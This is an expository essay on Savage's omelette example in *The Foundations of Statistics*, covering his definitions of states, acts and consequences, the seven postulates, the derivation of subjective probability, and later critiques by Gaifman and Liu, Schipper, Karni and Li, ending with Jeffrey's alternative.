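# Savage's omelette: the sixth egg and the framework of acts, states and consequences

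## What is the omelette problem, and what does Savage define with it?

The omelette problem is an example from decision theory, the study of how a person should choose when the outcome depends on facts they do not know. Leonard J. Savage uses it in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954, revised 1972), a founding text of the theory of subjective expected utility, to define the theory's basic terms. On that theory, a rational person weighs how good each possible outcome of a choice would be by how probable they believe it to be.

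In the example, a wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl when her husband comes in and offers to finish the omelette. A sixth egg, which may be rotten, lies unbroken beside the bowl. For some reason that Savage leaves open, the cook must either use this egg or waste it. He can break it into the bowl with the other five, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away without looking. What he gets depends on the egg:

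| Act | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, and five good eggs destroyed |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash |
| Throw away | five-egg omelette, and one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelette |

No act is best in both columns. The best act is to break the egg into the bowl if it is good and to throw it away if it is rotten. Breaking it into the saucer is never the best choice in hindsight, because the saucer always has to be washed, but many cautious cooks would do it anyway. Whether they are right depends on how likely the egg is to be rotten and how much washing a saucer matters compared with ruining breakfast.

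Savage (1917–1971) was an American mathematician who began in geometry. According to MacTutor's biography *Leonard Jimmie Savage*, he turned to statistics in 1944 at the suggestion of John von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory. Most statisticians of the time held what Savage calls an objectivistic view, on which probability belongs only to repeatable processes such as coin tosses. On that view, either it is meaningless to speak of the probability that this particular egg is rotten, or the probability is 1 if the egg is rotten and 0 if it isn't, and neither answer helps the cook. Savage's alternative, which he took mainly from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, treats probability as a particular individual's confidence in a particular proposition.

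The book's early chapters build a theory of how a highly idealised person would decide under uncertainty. The later ones try to show that the standard statistical methods of the day make sense under that theory. This part failed, and in the preface to the 1972 edition Savage called it a "rash and unfulfilled promise". Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, asks how a failed project in statistics could become such a success in economics. That success rests on the early chapters, which include the omelette.

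Giocoli finds the table's vocabulary already in Savage's 1951 review of a book by Abraham Wald, a statistician who treated statistical problems as choices among actions. Savage's example there is whether to carry an umbrella. Giocoli thinks he deliberately chose an everyday example because the umbrella question has the same form as a complicated statistical problem, so a rule that settles the first should also settle the second.

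### World, state and event

Savage first defines the *world* as "the object about which the person is concerned", which in the omelette problem is the sixth egg. A *state* is "a description of the world, leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". The egg has two states, good and rotten. Exactly one is the true state, and the cook does not know which.

The word "relevant" largely determines how much a state must describe. The table omits the egg's colour, its weight and the hen that laid it because they don't affect anything the cook cares about. If the cook's wife hated brown eggs, a description that left out the colour would no longer be a state.

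An *event* is a set of states. A single egg allows only four events: the egg is good, it is rotten, it is one or the other, or it is both at once (the empty set, which Savage calls the vacuous event). The idea is more useful when the world is a dozen eggs, any of which may be rotten. That world has 2¹² = 4,096 states. The event that exactly one egg is rotten contains 12 of them, and the event that at least one is rotten contains 4,095, all except the state in which every egg is good. Events in this sense have no place in time. Any date is part of the description, so "the egg was rotten on Tuesday" is an event that either obtains or does not.

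Worlds can also nest. Suppose that the person cares only about the one brown egg in the dozen. "The brown egg is rotten" is then a complete state of the one-egg world, but in the world of the dozen it covers 2,048 states, one for each possible condition of the other eleven eggs. The smaller world therefore groups the states of the larger one without discarding any.

Savage decides against settling the choice of world once and for all by using the whole history of the universe, although he holds that using the larger of two worlds does no harm in principle. He mainly objects that the idea is too vague, and he doubts that anyone could make it precise without losing its universality. Small worlds made for a particular purpose are also easier to work with.

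### Consequence and act

A *consequence* is "anything that may happen to the person". Savage uses the term broadly enough to take in money, life, health, the approval of friends, the well-being of others and the will of God. He suggests that consequences might also be called "states of the person, as opposed to states of the world". In the table, the columns describe states of the world, such as the egg being rotten, which the cook can neither choose nor see. The cells describe the resulting states of the cook, such as going without an omelette, and these are what he has reason to care about.

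"States of the person" can include things the person never notices. *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet* (2023) points out that a cook who throws the egg away never finds out whether it was good. His breakfast is the same either way, but the bottom row of the table has two different entries because Savage counts wasting a good egg as something that happens to the cook, even if he never learns of it.

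Each cell of the table holds one definite consequence. Heckerman and Shachter stress in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* that once the person has chosen an act, the state of the world completely determines the consequence. The cook may be very unsure what he will have for breakfast, but only because he is unsure about the egg.

This is what allows Savage to define an *act* as a function that attaches a consequence to each state of the world. A function here is just a rule that gives one output for every input. If *f* stands for "break into bowl", then the whole of *f* is:

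*f*(good) = six-egg omelette

*f*(rotten) = no omelette, and five good eggs destroyed

An act is a row of the table, defined only by its consequence in each state, so the physical movements involved are not part of it. Two acts with the same consequence in every state are therefore the same act, as Savage sees no point in telling them apart. Suppose a cook could throw the egg away with either hand. If he does not care which hand he uses, the two rows are identical and he has no choice to make between them. If he does care, perhaps because his right wrist hurts, the pain is a consequence and belongs in the cells, so the rows differ and there are two acts. The rule is harmless as long as the consequences include everything that could give the person a reason to prefer one course of action to another.

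Heckerman and Shachter borrow Savage's scheme but leave "act" undefined, as many decision analysts do, and say that the act and the state together determine the consequence. Their table looks the same as Savage's, but for them breaking the egg is still something the cook does.

Savage's definition also includes many acts that no cook could perform. Six consequences and two states allow 6 × 6 = 36 functions, of which the table lists three. One of the other thirty-three gives a six-egg omelette with no saucer to wash whether the sixth egg is good or rotten. In the summary of postulates at the end of the book, Savage calls acts "arbitrary functions" from states to consequences. The three in the table are the *available* acts, the ones the cook can choose.

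### A cook who does not know what a rotten egg will do

Savage himself raises two objections to this scheme. One is that people often do not know what their acts will lead to, even given the state of the world. The cook might not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelette. The cell for "break into bowl" and "rotten" would then have no definite entry, and the act would not be a function from states to consequences.

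Savage's answer is to add states. There are two possible conditions of the egg and two possible answers to the culinary question, which makes four states. He does not draw the larger table, but the original one supplies every entry except the last in the top row:

| Act | Good egg; a rotten one would spoil the omelette | Good egg; a rotten one would not spoil it | Rotten egg, which spoils the omelette | Rotten egg, which does not spoil it |
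|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelette | six-egg omelette | no omelette, and five good eggs destroyed | edible omelette with one rotten egg in it |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash | six-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash |
| Throw away | five-egg omelette, and one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelette, and one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelette | five-egg omelette |

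Every cell is definite again. The cook's ignorance about what his act would do has become ignorance about which state is true, and the scheme already has a place for that. (The first two columns are identical, so for these particular acts three states would have been enough.)

Savage thinks it "obvious" that the same move works "in the greatest generality", though he adds that a thorough analysis might not be trivial. Later writers have turned it into something like a rule of method. According to *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse*, a paper on probability in quantum physics, a person who does not know which consequence an act would have in some state has divided up the problem incorrectly. Put that strongly, the rule is very hard to refute, since any apparent counterexample can be blamed on a badly drawn table. In *Savage's Omelet* (1977), the philosopher Richard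 Jeffrey was less ready to assume that the move works in general.

### Plans, and two proverbs

The other objection is that one decision leads to others, which the table leaves out. If the rotten egg goes into the bowl, the cook has to find something else for breakfast and appease his "justifiably furious wife", in Savage's words.

This time the remedy is to add acts. The single row "break into bowl" should be split into several, such as "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast", or the same plan with breakfast at a nearby restaurant instead of toast. Both plans give a six-egg omelette when the egg is good. They differ only when it is rotten, but that makes them different functions and therefore different acts. The apparent chain of decisions over a morning becomes one decision, made now, among complete plans.

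The original table already contains a plan of this kind. "Break into saucer" yields a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and a five-egg omelette if it is rotten, so it must mean "break into saucer, then add the egg to the bowl only if it is good". The cook has to wash a saucer to find out whether the egg is good, and he has decided beforehand what to do in either case. Wald had described statistical procedures in the same way. In Giocoli's account of his work, a decision function is a rule that assigns an action to every possible result of an experiment. Savage draws the practical lesson that experimenters should choose the experiment and the analysis together, but he says most of them collect their data and then expect a statistician to tell them what to conclude.

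He sums up the issue with two proverbs. "Look before you leap" stands for choosing a whole plan in advance, and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" stands for putting off later choices until they arise. He thinks both are partly right. One should look before leaping as long as looking does not take too much time or effort, but nobody can prepare for every bridge he might have to cross.

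The trouble is that the number of possible plans grows quickly. If a plan must specify one of two responses to each of ten possible contingencies, there are 1,024 possible plans. Carried to its logical extreme, "look before you leap" would require a person to consider every possible policy for the rest of his life, in light of every possible state of the world, and choose one on the spot. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous" because no human being could come close to doing it, not because the person might regret the choice if things turned out differently. Even planning a picnic or playing a game of chess this way is beyond us.

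Savage keeps the principle anyway. He argues that crossing a bridge when one comes to it still means solving a decision problem, though a smaller one. The person deliberately narrows attention to a world small enough to make looking before leaping possible. The omelette table describes such a world. It leaves out lunch, the price of eggs and the future of the marriage, so the cook can compare every act in every state.

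How much Savage concedes here is disputed. In *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds*, Binmore (2007) uses the proverbs to define a small world as one in which it is always feasible to look before you leap, and he calls any other world large. He reads Savage as holding that the theory is genuinely valid only in small worlds. Savage's own words are compatible with a more ambitious view. He calls the demand on human powers ridiculous, but later in the book he still treats a single grand decision about how to live as the ideal case ("tongue in cheek", he says). He writes there that any claim to realism depends on the idea that some of the separate decisions people actually face reproduce that grand decision in miniature. A small world would then be a workable substitute for the large one, and he goes on to ask formally when the substitute can be trusted.

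Either way, someone has to decide where the small world ends. Savage says he cannot formulate criteria for choosing small worlds, and he doubts that complete and sharply defined principles exist. He suggests that the choice may be "a matter of judgment and experience", and takes some comfort in everyone having a lot of practice at it and mostly agreeing.

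## How does the theory get from preferences to a probability that the egg is rotten?

Suppose that the cook could put a number, a utility, on how good each of the six consequences would be for him. The utilities in this table are fictitious:

| Act | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | 10 | 0 | 10*p* |
| Break into saucer | 9 | 7 | 7 + 2*p* |
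| Throw away | 7 | 8 | 8 − *p* |

Let *p* be the probability that the sixth egg is good, so the probability that it is rotten is 1 − *p*. An act's expected utility is the average of its two utilities, weighted by these probabilities. For the saucer, that is 9*p* + 7(1 − *p*) = 7 + 2*p*.

Throwing the egg away has the highest expected utility if *p* is below 1/3, the saucer if *p* is between 1/3 and 7/8, and the bowl if *p* is above 7/8. If the cook thinks the egg is equally likely to be good or rotten, the expected utilities are 5 for the bowl, 8 for the saucer and 7.5 for throwing the egg away, so he should use the saucer. The saucer has the highest expected utility over more than half the range of *p*, even though it is never the best choice once the cook knows whether the egg is good.

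Savage starts only with the person's preferences among acts. He doesn't assume the probability or the six utilities that the calculation needs. Preferring one act to another means, roughly, that the person would choose the first if those two were the only acts available.

Nobody could work out *p* from a single choice. A cook who throws the egg away may think that it is probably rotten, or he may just hate washing up. If a dirty saucer lowered his utility by 3 units instead of 1, breaking the egg into the saucer would never be his best act. He would throw the egg away at any *p* below 8/11, even if he were 70 per cent confident that it was good.

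### A bet on two eggs

Savage separates what a person believes from what he wants by keeping the prize fixed and varying the event on which it depends. In his example, a person has taken a brown egg and a white egg from the icebox and is about to open them. To learn which egg he thinks is more likely to be good, we ask him to name one. We pay him a dollar if that egg is good and nothing if it is rotten. Either way, we exchange both of his eggs for two that are guaranteed to be good. If he names the brown egg, then it is more probable to him that the brown egg is good than that the white one is.

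The exchange matters because the person would otherwise have another stake in the eggs. Suppose he badly needed the brown egg for a cake. A dollar might then be worth more to him as consolation for a rotten brown egg than as a bonus on top of a good one, and he might bet on the white egg even though he thought the brown one more likely to be good. With the exchange, he has two good eggs in every state, and only the dollar depends on his guess:

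| Bet | Both good | Only brown good | Only white good | Both rotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the brown egg | $1 | $1 | nothing | nothing |
| On the white egg | $1 | nothing | $1 | nothing |

Savage objects to asking a person directly which egg he thinks is more likely to be good, though that would be easier. He argues that a state of mind is irrelevant to a theory of decision if it shows only in answers to questions. As a compromise, he allows asking the person what he would do if someone offered him the bet.

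A real choice among several options shows only which one a person prefers most. If a hot man is offered a swim, a shower or a glass of beer and chooses the swim, we can no longer find out how he ranks the other two, because he already has his swim. Savage passes on a solution from his colleague W. Allen Wallis. The man ranks all three, knowing that the experimenter will draw two of them at random and give him whichever he ranked higher, so he has a reason to rank every pair honestly.

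### The seven postulates

One guess about two eggs gives only one comparison. To get numbers, Savage needs the person's preferences among all acts to fit together, and he lays down seven postulates for this:

- P1: The person can compare any two acts, though he may be indifferent between them, and his preferences are transitive: if he likes *f* at least as much as *g*, and *g* at least as much as *h*, he likes *f* at least as much as *h*. This puts all acts into one ranking, so any finite set of available acts has a best one (or several tied for best).
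- P2 (the sure-thing principle): If two acts have the same consequences as each other throughout some event, the person's preference between them does not depend on what those shared consequences are. This gives a meaning to preference "given" an event, which is roughly what the person would prefer if he knew that the event obtained.
- P3: If the person prefers one consequence to another, he also prefers it given any event that he does not regard as virtually impossible. This lets a consequence have the same value in every state.
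- P4: Which of two events the person would rather bet on does not depend on the prize. This turns the bet on the eggs into a definition of "more probable than".
- P5: The person prefers at least one consequence to another. Otherwise there would be nothing worth betting for.
- P6: Suppose the person prefers one act to another, and take any consequence, however good or bad. He can divide the states into finitely many events so small that putting this consequence into either act, on any one of those events, would not change his preference. This is what makes numerical probabilities possible.
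- P7: If the person likes every possible consequence of *g* at least as much as he likes the act *f* as a whole, he likes *g* at least as much as *f*. The same holds with "at most" in place of "at least". This extends the theory to acts with infinitely many possible consequences.

The bets on the two eggs illustrate P2. Each bet pays a dollar if both eggs are good. If instead neither bet paid anything in that case, the person should still choose the same egg. Economists' best-known counterexamples to the theory, by Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg, challenge this postulate.

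Savage introduces the sure-thing principle with a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republicans would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrats would. He therefore buys it without knowing who will win. Pawitan and Lee (2021) point out in *On rereading Savage* that this example has only two acts, buying and not buying, whereas P2 relates one pair of acts to another pair. They think the example better illustrates dominance, the principle that an act is better if its consequences are better whatever happens.

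A 2020 paper by Hartmann reportedly shows that P7 makes P3 redundant. If so, someone who thinks the value of a consequence can vary with the state cannot repair the theory just by deleting P3.

### From bets to numbers

Savage proves that if a person's preferences satisfy the seven postulates, there is exactly one finitely additive probability *P* on the events, together with a utility *U* on the consequences, such that for any two acts *f* and *g*:

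the person likes *g* at least as much as *f* if and only if EU(*g*) ≥ EU(*f*).

EU stands for expected utility. If an act has the consequences *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ on the events *E*₁, …, *E*ₙ, its expected utility is

*P*(*E*₁)*U*(*x*₁) + … + *P*(*E*ₙ)*U*(*x*ₙ).

"Finitely additive" means that if two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. The same then holds for any finite number of such events, but it need not hold for an infinite sequence of them.

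The utility is unique up to scale and zero point, so we can multiply all the utilities by the same positive number, and add the same number to all of them, without changing any preference. If we multiplied the cook's utilities by 10 and added 50, his thresholds would still be 1/3 and 7/8. The utility must also be bounded, which means it has an upper and a lower limit. Savage did not know this in 1954. He and Peter Fishburn discovered it later, and he reports in the revised edition that it surprised him.

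The proof begins by ranking one event as more probable than another if the person would rather stake a prize on it. Savage uses P1 to P5 to show that this ranking has the properties one would expect. For example, suppose the person would rather bet on *B* than on *C*, and a third event *D* cannot happen together with either. The person should still prefer the bet on *B* if both bets also pay when *D* happens.

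P6 then turns the ranking into numbers. It implies that if *C* is more probable than *B*, the person can divide the states into pieces so small that *C* is still more probable than *B* together with any one piece. To make this plausible, Savage suggests choosing a coin and imagining many tosses. The coin need not be fair, as long as each particular sequence of heads and tails is so improbable that adding it to *B* would not change the person's ranking.

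From this Savage proves that the states can be divided into *n* equally probable events, for any number *n*. These events work like the equal divisions on a ruler. To measure another event, we find the largest number of them that together are no more probable than that event, and divide that number by *n*. As *n* grows, this fraction approaches a limit, which is the event's probability.

The procedure is easiest to follow with a coin the cook believes to be fair. Three tosses have eight equally probable sequences. Suppose he would rather bet on the sixth egg being good than on any six of these sequences, but would rather bet on any seven of them than on the egg. Then *p* is between 6/8 and 7/8. Given the utilities in the table, this is enough to show that he should use the saucer. Ten tosses have 1,024 sequences, which would let him locate *p* within an interval of about a thousandth.

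The last step is to find the utilities. Savage first shows that, at least for acts with finitely many consequences, a person is indifferent between two acts that offer the same consequences with the same probabilities, whatever events the consequences depend on. This lets Savage use a method that von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had developed for cases in which the probabilities are already known.

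We can set the utility of a six-egg omelette at 10 and the utility of losing the omelette and five good eggs at 0. If the cook thinks a five-egg omelette for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of the six-egg omelette and a 20 per cent chance of no omelette, the five-egg omelette has a utility of 8.

Such a probability always exists because P6 rules out consequences that are infinitely good or infinitely bad. Savage considers the suggestion that immediate death is infinitely bad, and replies that nobody who would cross the street to greet a friend really thinks so.

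Savage thinks a probability derived from the cook's preferences can still help the cook decide what to prefer, because some preferences are easier to form than others. He mainly wants to use the postulates "to police my own decisions for consistency" and to make complicated decisions depend on simpler ones. The cook may be unsure whether to use the saucer but quite sure how he would bet on the egg against a few coin tosses.

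The postulates don't determine which bets the cook should prefer, though. Two cooks looking at the same egg could satisfy all seven, one with *p* at 0.2 and the other with *p* at 0.9.

### Why the omelette table is too small

Measuring *p* depended mostly on the coin tosses, and the omelette table has none. With only two states, the cook can say whether the egg is more likely to be good than rotten, but this does not give him a value for *p*. If he thinks it more likely to be good, *p* could be 0.6, in which case he should use the saucer, or 0.9, in which case he should use the bowl.

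The table also violates P6. If the cook thinks the egg might be rotten, then "rotten" is more probable than the empty event. P6 then requires him to divide the states into pieces that are each less probable than "rotten". But one piece has to contain the state "rotten", and that piece can't be less probable than "rotten".

The same argument works for any single state in any world. If the postulates hold, every state must have probability zero, so there must be infinitely many states. Savage accepts this, and says that even a small world needs infinitely many states to satisfy the postulates.

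The omelette problem therefore needs a larger world, such as one that contains both the egg and an endless series of coin tosses. Each state then describes the condition of the egg and the result of every toss. "Rotten" is an event containing infinitely many states, and the cook can divide it as finely as he likes. His three acts have the same consequences as before, because breakfast does not depend on the coin. Finitely many tosses would not be enough. Ten tosses and one egg, for example, make 2,048 states, at least one of which must have a positive probability.

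A cook could have a *p* of 0.9 and the utilities in the table, always choose the act with the highest expected utility, and still violate P6 because his world has too few states. It would be odd to call him irrational for that. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, distinguish P1 to P5, which anyone who maximises expected utility must satisfy, from P6, a technical assumption about how rich the world is.

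They replace P6 with weaker conditions that allow some finite worlds, such as one with *n* equally probable states and only two consequences. One of these conditions applies when a better consequence throughout some event would make a person prefer an act to another act, and a worse consequence would make them prefer the other act. It must then be possible to split the event so that the better consequence on one part and the worse on the other make the person exactly indifferent between the two acts. The omelette table fails even this condition, because "good" is a single state and cannot be split.

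In *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, Gaifman and Liu instead outline how to enlarge a finite world. They start with a finite model that satisfies P1 to P5, build a series of larger and larger finite models from it, and end with an infinite model that also satisfies P6.

### The acts that the cook cannot choose

The theory needs many more acts as well as more states. Even in the two-state table, ranking all 36 functions means comparing 630 pairs, whereas the cook has only three available acts and so three pairs to compare.

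The theory needs the other acts to get a probability from the cook's preferences. Breaking the egg into the bowl is already a bet that the egg is good, which gives him a six-egg omelette if he wins and no omelette if he loses. To use these prizes to find out whether he thinks the egg is more likely to be good than rotten, we would have to ask him to compare this bet with the opposite one, an act that gives him a six-egg omelette only if the sixth egg is rotten. No cook can do this, and it is disputed whether he can have a sensible preference about it.

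Once the world includes endless coin tosses, the number of acts becomes infinite, which leads to a different kind of problem, concerning dominance. In *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, Li (2026) defines one act as strictly dominating another if its consequence is at least as good in every state and strictly better throughout some event that is not null. An event is null if it makes no difference to the person's preferences, so its probability is zero. It seems obvious that a rational person would always prefer the dominating act.

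Li and Jingni Yang prove that the postulates are incompatible with this principle when every set of states is an event, every function from states to consequences is an act, and the consequences form a continuous scale, such as amounts of money. The proof needs no further assumption if the states can be listed one by one. If there are too many to list, as with endless sequences of coin tosses, it also uses the axiom of constructibility, an assumption about sets that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute.

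The proof depends on the probability being only finitely additive. There is then an event *A* with positive probability that consists of an infinite sequence of pieces, *E*₁, *E*₂, *E*₃ and so on, each with probability zero. The proof compares a certain five-egg omelette with the same omelette plus a small bonus if *A* occurs. The bonus is worth 1 unit of utility on *E*₁, 1/2 on *E*₂, 1/3 on *E*₃, and so on.

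The act with the bonus is better in every state in *A* and no worse anywhere else. But the first hundred pieces add nothing to its expected utility, because together they have probability zero, and on all the others the bonus is worth less than 1/100, so the total gain is less than 1/100. The same reasoning with the first *n* pieces shows that the gain is less than 1/*n* for every *n*, so it must be zero, and the person is indifferent between the two acts.

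Wakker (1993), in *Savage's Axioms Usually Imply Violation of Strict Stochastic Dominance*, had already found an example in which a person who satisfies all the postulates is willing to exchange an act for one certain to turn out worse. Li's result is more general because it applies to every set of preferences that satisfies the postulates under the conditions above.

This problem cannot arise with the omelette's six consequences, because there is a smallest possible improvement, and an improvement of at least that size on an event with positive probability always raises expected utility. *Savage Without Monotonicity*, a 2026 paper on the problem, lists several other ways to avoid it, including an explicit dominance axiom and countable additivity, which extends the addition rule for probabilities to infinite series of events.

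Li argues that restricting the events and requiring countable additivity would mean giving up Savage's ambition to cover every act. But Savage was not very attached to that ambition, since he thought it largely a matter of taste whether every set of states should count as an event, and said that a more limited domain might have been "mildly preferable" throughout. He was more reluctant to require countable additivity, because he knew of no argument that a person who violated it would be inconsistent or unreasonable. One such argument may be that a person who violates it can be indifferent to a bonus that he has a real chance of getting.

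## Can every decision be written as such a table?

The cook gave the five-egg omelette a utility of 8 by comparing a gamble with having it for certain, whether the sixth egg is good or rotten. An act with the same consequence in every state is a *constant act*, and Savage needs one for every consequence. When he says that a person prefers one consequence to another, he means that the person prefers the corresponding constant act. His proof depends on the existence of these acts, as Gaifman and Liu point out, but he never lists it as a postulate.

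The omelette table has no constant acts, meaning acts with the same consequence in every state. Recombining its cells cannot produce one either, because each of the six consequences appears in only one column. Throwing the sixth egg away leaves a five-egg omelette in both states, but the consequences differ because Savage counts a wasted good egg as part of the consequence.

Three consequences are possible if the egg is good, and the other three if it is rotten. So only 3 × 3 = 9 of the 36 functions give each state a consequence that could happen in it, and nobody could carry out the other 27. None of the nine is constant. Three of them are the acts in the table. Another gives the cook a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and a five-egg omelette if it is rotten, with no saucer to wash in either case. He can't choose this act because he doesn't know whether the egg is good, but someone who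 knew could do it for him.

### A good omelette from a rotten egg

Fishburn noticed the difficulty in 1970. According to Gaifman and Liu, he observed that different states may allow different consequences, and that two states may have none in common, as in the omelette table. He knew of no set of postulates that avoided the problem.

Gaifman and Liu use the omelette to show how much Savage asks for. A constant "six-egg omelette" act would have to produce a good six-egg omelette even from five good eggs and a rotten one. They accept that the cook can imagine such a miracle, but object that he must also take it seriously enough to rank it alongside real options. The same problem arises in ordinary decisions. For a traveller choosing between the plane and the train, "arrived by plane" is not a possible consequence in the state where the airline has cancelled the flight.

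One solution would be to replace each consequence with a sum of money that the cook values equally, since he could receive money in either state. Gaifman and Liu (2015) reject this in *Context-Dependent Utilities*. They find it unclear what such an equivalence means for someone who has to finish making an omelette. The theory would also lose its main attraction, its ability to handle consequences other than money, if the cook had to price everything in dollars before using it.

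### Making do with two constant acts

Their own repair needs only two constant acts. None of the six consequences is suitable, so suppose a neighbour offers to take all the eggs and give the cook either breakfast at a café, which he prefers, or a slice of dry toast. He could have either one whatever the state of the sixth egg. Suppose also that the world includes a long series of coin tosses.

The cook first ranks bets whose prize is the café breakfast if some event happens and toast if it does not. Savage's derivation of probabilities needs only two prizes, so these bets determine the cook's probability for every event.

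The toast has a utility of 0 and the café breakfast for certain has a utility of 1. Gaifman and Liu prove that for any act he ranks between the two, such as breaking the egg into the saucer, there is some event for which a bet on the café breakfast, with toast otherwise, is exactly as good to him as that act. The act's utility is the probability of the event. If the event is "at least one head in two tosses of a fair coin", the saucer has a utility of 3/4. For an act better than the café breakfast, the bet is on the act instead. If a 50 per cent chance of the act, with toast otherwise, is as good as the café breakfast for certain, the act has a utility of 2.

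The cook values consequences last, and values each one only in states where it can occur. To value the six-egg omelette, he considers an act that gives him the omelette if the egg is good and toast if it is rotten, both of which are possible. Suppose this act has a utility of 0.6, toast has a utility of 0, and the egg has a 0.8 probability of being good. The omelette must then have a utility of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Expected utilities calculated from such values agree with the cook's preferences among acts.

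The cook still has to rank acts that he can't choose, but fewer of them. Without the coin, the two new consequences bring the total to 8 × 8 = 64 functions, but he needs to rank only the 5 × 5 = 25 that could happen.

One of the repair's two drawbacks is that, unlike Savage's theorem, it does not cover every act with infinitely many consequences. Savage admitted that allowing only finitely many consequences might seem "almost no requirement at all" in practice, but he thought the same argument would make infinite sets irrelevant to all of applied mathematics. Gaifman and Liu reply that his system is meant as a philosophical foundation for personal probability, and that only finite problems matter for this purpose.

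The other drawback is that the value of a consequence may now depend on the event in which it occurs. Two acts that offer the same consequences with the same probabilities therefore need not be equally good, although Savage proved that in his framework they must be.

### Impossible acts in a complete table

Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, argues that impossible acts appear in any table whose states are fully specified, meaning that each state gives the consequence of every action. In Schipper's example, a person can own a firm or not, and ends up with $100 or nothing:

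| Action | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own the firm | $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Don't own it | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 |

There are 16 functions from these states to the two consequences, but only four are coherent, meaning that in each state some action leads to the consequence the function assigns. The function that pays $100 in every state is incoherent because no action leads to $100 in state 4. Adding an action that might pay $100 in state 4 does not help, because a complete table must then split state 4 into one state in which the new action pays and another in which it doesn't. Every constant act is therefore incoherent.

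This is a problem even for the café breakfast. If accepting the neighbour's offer is one of the actions, a complete table includes a state in which the café is closed. The repair works only if the cook treats such states as virtually impossible.

Schipper discusses three responses and finds all of them unsatisfactory. One is to keep only the states in which each consequence results from some action, which for the firm means states 2 and 3. But this rules out the other two states without any evidence that the person considers them impossible. It would also leave no states at all for the omelette, since three acts cannot lead to six different consequences in one state.

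We could instead keep all the states and drop the incoherent acts. The person's choices would then reveal less about their beliefs. Every coherent act pays $100 in state 1 and nothing in state 4, so the choices of someone who maximises expected utility don't depend on how probable those states are. Leaving such states out is harmless for that person, but it can change the choice of someone who considers several probability distributions and judges each act by its lowest expected value. In Schipper's example, leaving out a state where both acts lose $36 reverses the second person's choice.

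We could also accept incoherent acts. Savage wrote in a 1971 letter that he was "prepared to live with them until something better comes along". But nobody knows how to offer someone a real choice between such acts, or how to interpret the answer.

### When the act affects the state

The sixth egg is already good or rotten before the cook touches it. Many decisions are different. Briggs (2014), in *Lecture 3*, describes a student who would rather go to a blues festival than study for an exam, and who draws up this table of utilities:

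| Act | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Skip studying | 5 | −5 |
| Study | 3 | −7 |

Skipping is better by 2 in both columns, so it has the higher expected utility whatever probability the student gives to passing. By this reasoning nobody should ever study for anything. The mistake is to use the same probability of passing in both rows. Suppose the chance of passing is 0.3 if the student skips and 0.8 if the student studies. The expected utilities are then:

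Skip: 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × (−5) = −2

Study: 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−7) = 1

A defender of Savage can say that the student has chosen the wrong states, because states must not depend on acts. The remedy is to let each state say what each act would lead to:

| Act | Pass either way (0.3) | Pass only with study (0.5) | Fail either way (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip studying | 5 | −5 | −5 |
| Study | 3 | 3 | −7 |

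The expected utilities are again −2 and 1, and skipping no longer dominates, because studying is better by 8 in the middle column. (The table leaves out a fourth state, in which the student passes only by skipping. Giving it a positive probability would not change the expected utilities as long as the chances of passing stayed at 0.3 and 0.8.)

In *States of nature and the nature of states*, Karni (2017) builds all states from actions and their feasible consequences. For the omelette, the actions are to inspect the egg in the bowl, to inspect it in the saucer, and to throw it away uninspected. Each inspection can turn out well or badly. Throwing the egg away has only one observable result, a five-egg omelette, so Karni merges the two entries in Savage's bottom row. This makes four states, including two in which inspecting the same egg in the bowl and in the saucer would give opposite results.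 If the cook believes that inspection is infallible, he treats those two as null, which leaves Savage's "good" and "rotten". Karni sees it as an advantage that this depends on the cook's beliefs rather than an observer's assumptions.

Karni acknowledges a drawback of these states. A patient who has surgery at one hospital never learns how it would have gone at another, and a student who studies and passes never learns whether skipping would have been enough. Nobody could therefore settle a bet on "pass only with study", which is awkward for a theory that derives probabilities from bets. The new states also bring back the impossible acts, because a constant act that includes passing would require the student to pass even in the state "fail either way".

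Karni answers that some acts beyond the basic actions are feasible. In a horse race, an act that makes the same horse win in every state is imaginary, but people do bet money on the winner. Such bets are enough to find a person's probabilities for results that everyone can observe, but not for results that nobody will ever observe.

The freedom to redraw the states also makes the theory harder to test. In Ellsberg's experiment, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on green, but would rather bet on "green or blue" than on "red or blue". This violates the sure-thing principle, because a blue ball pays the same on both bets in each pair. Schipper adds a state in which the experimenter's description was wrong and only the two popular bets pay. Suppose the prize is $100, and a person expects 30 balls of each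 colour and treats the added state as one more ball. The expected winnings are then about $34 for red, $33 for green, $67 for "green or blue" and $66 for "red or blue", so the popular choices maximise expected utility.

### Jeffrey's alternative

Jeffrey gave up the division into acts, states and consequences. His book *The Logic of Decision* (1965) was meant to handle states that depend on acts without using any causal concepts, according to Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*. As Jeffrey explains in *Chapter 4: Decision*, an option is a proposition that the person can decide to make true, such as "I study". Its desirability is the average of the utilities of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities given that it is true:

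desirability of *A* = *P*(*S*₁ | *A*) × *U*(*A* and *S*₁) + … + *P*(*S*ₙ | *A*) × *U*(*A* and *S*ₙ)

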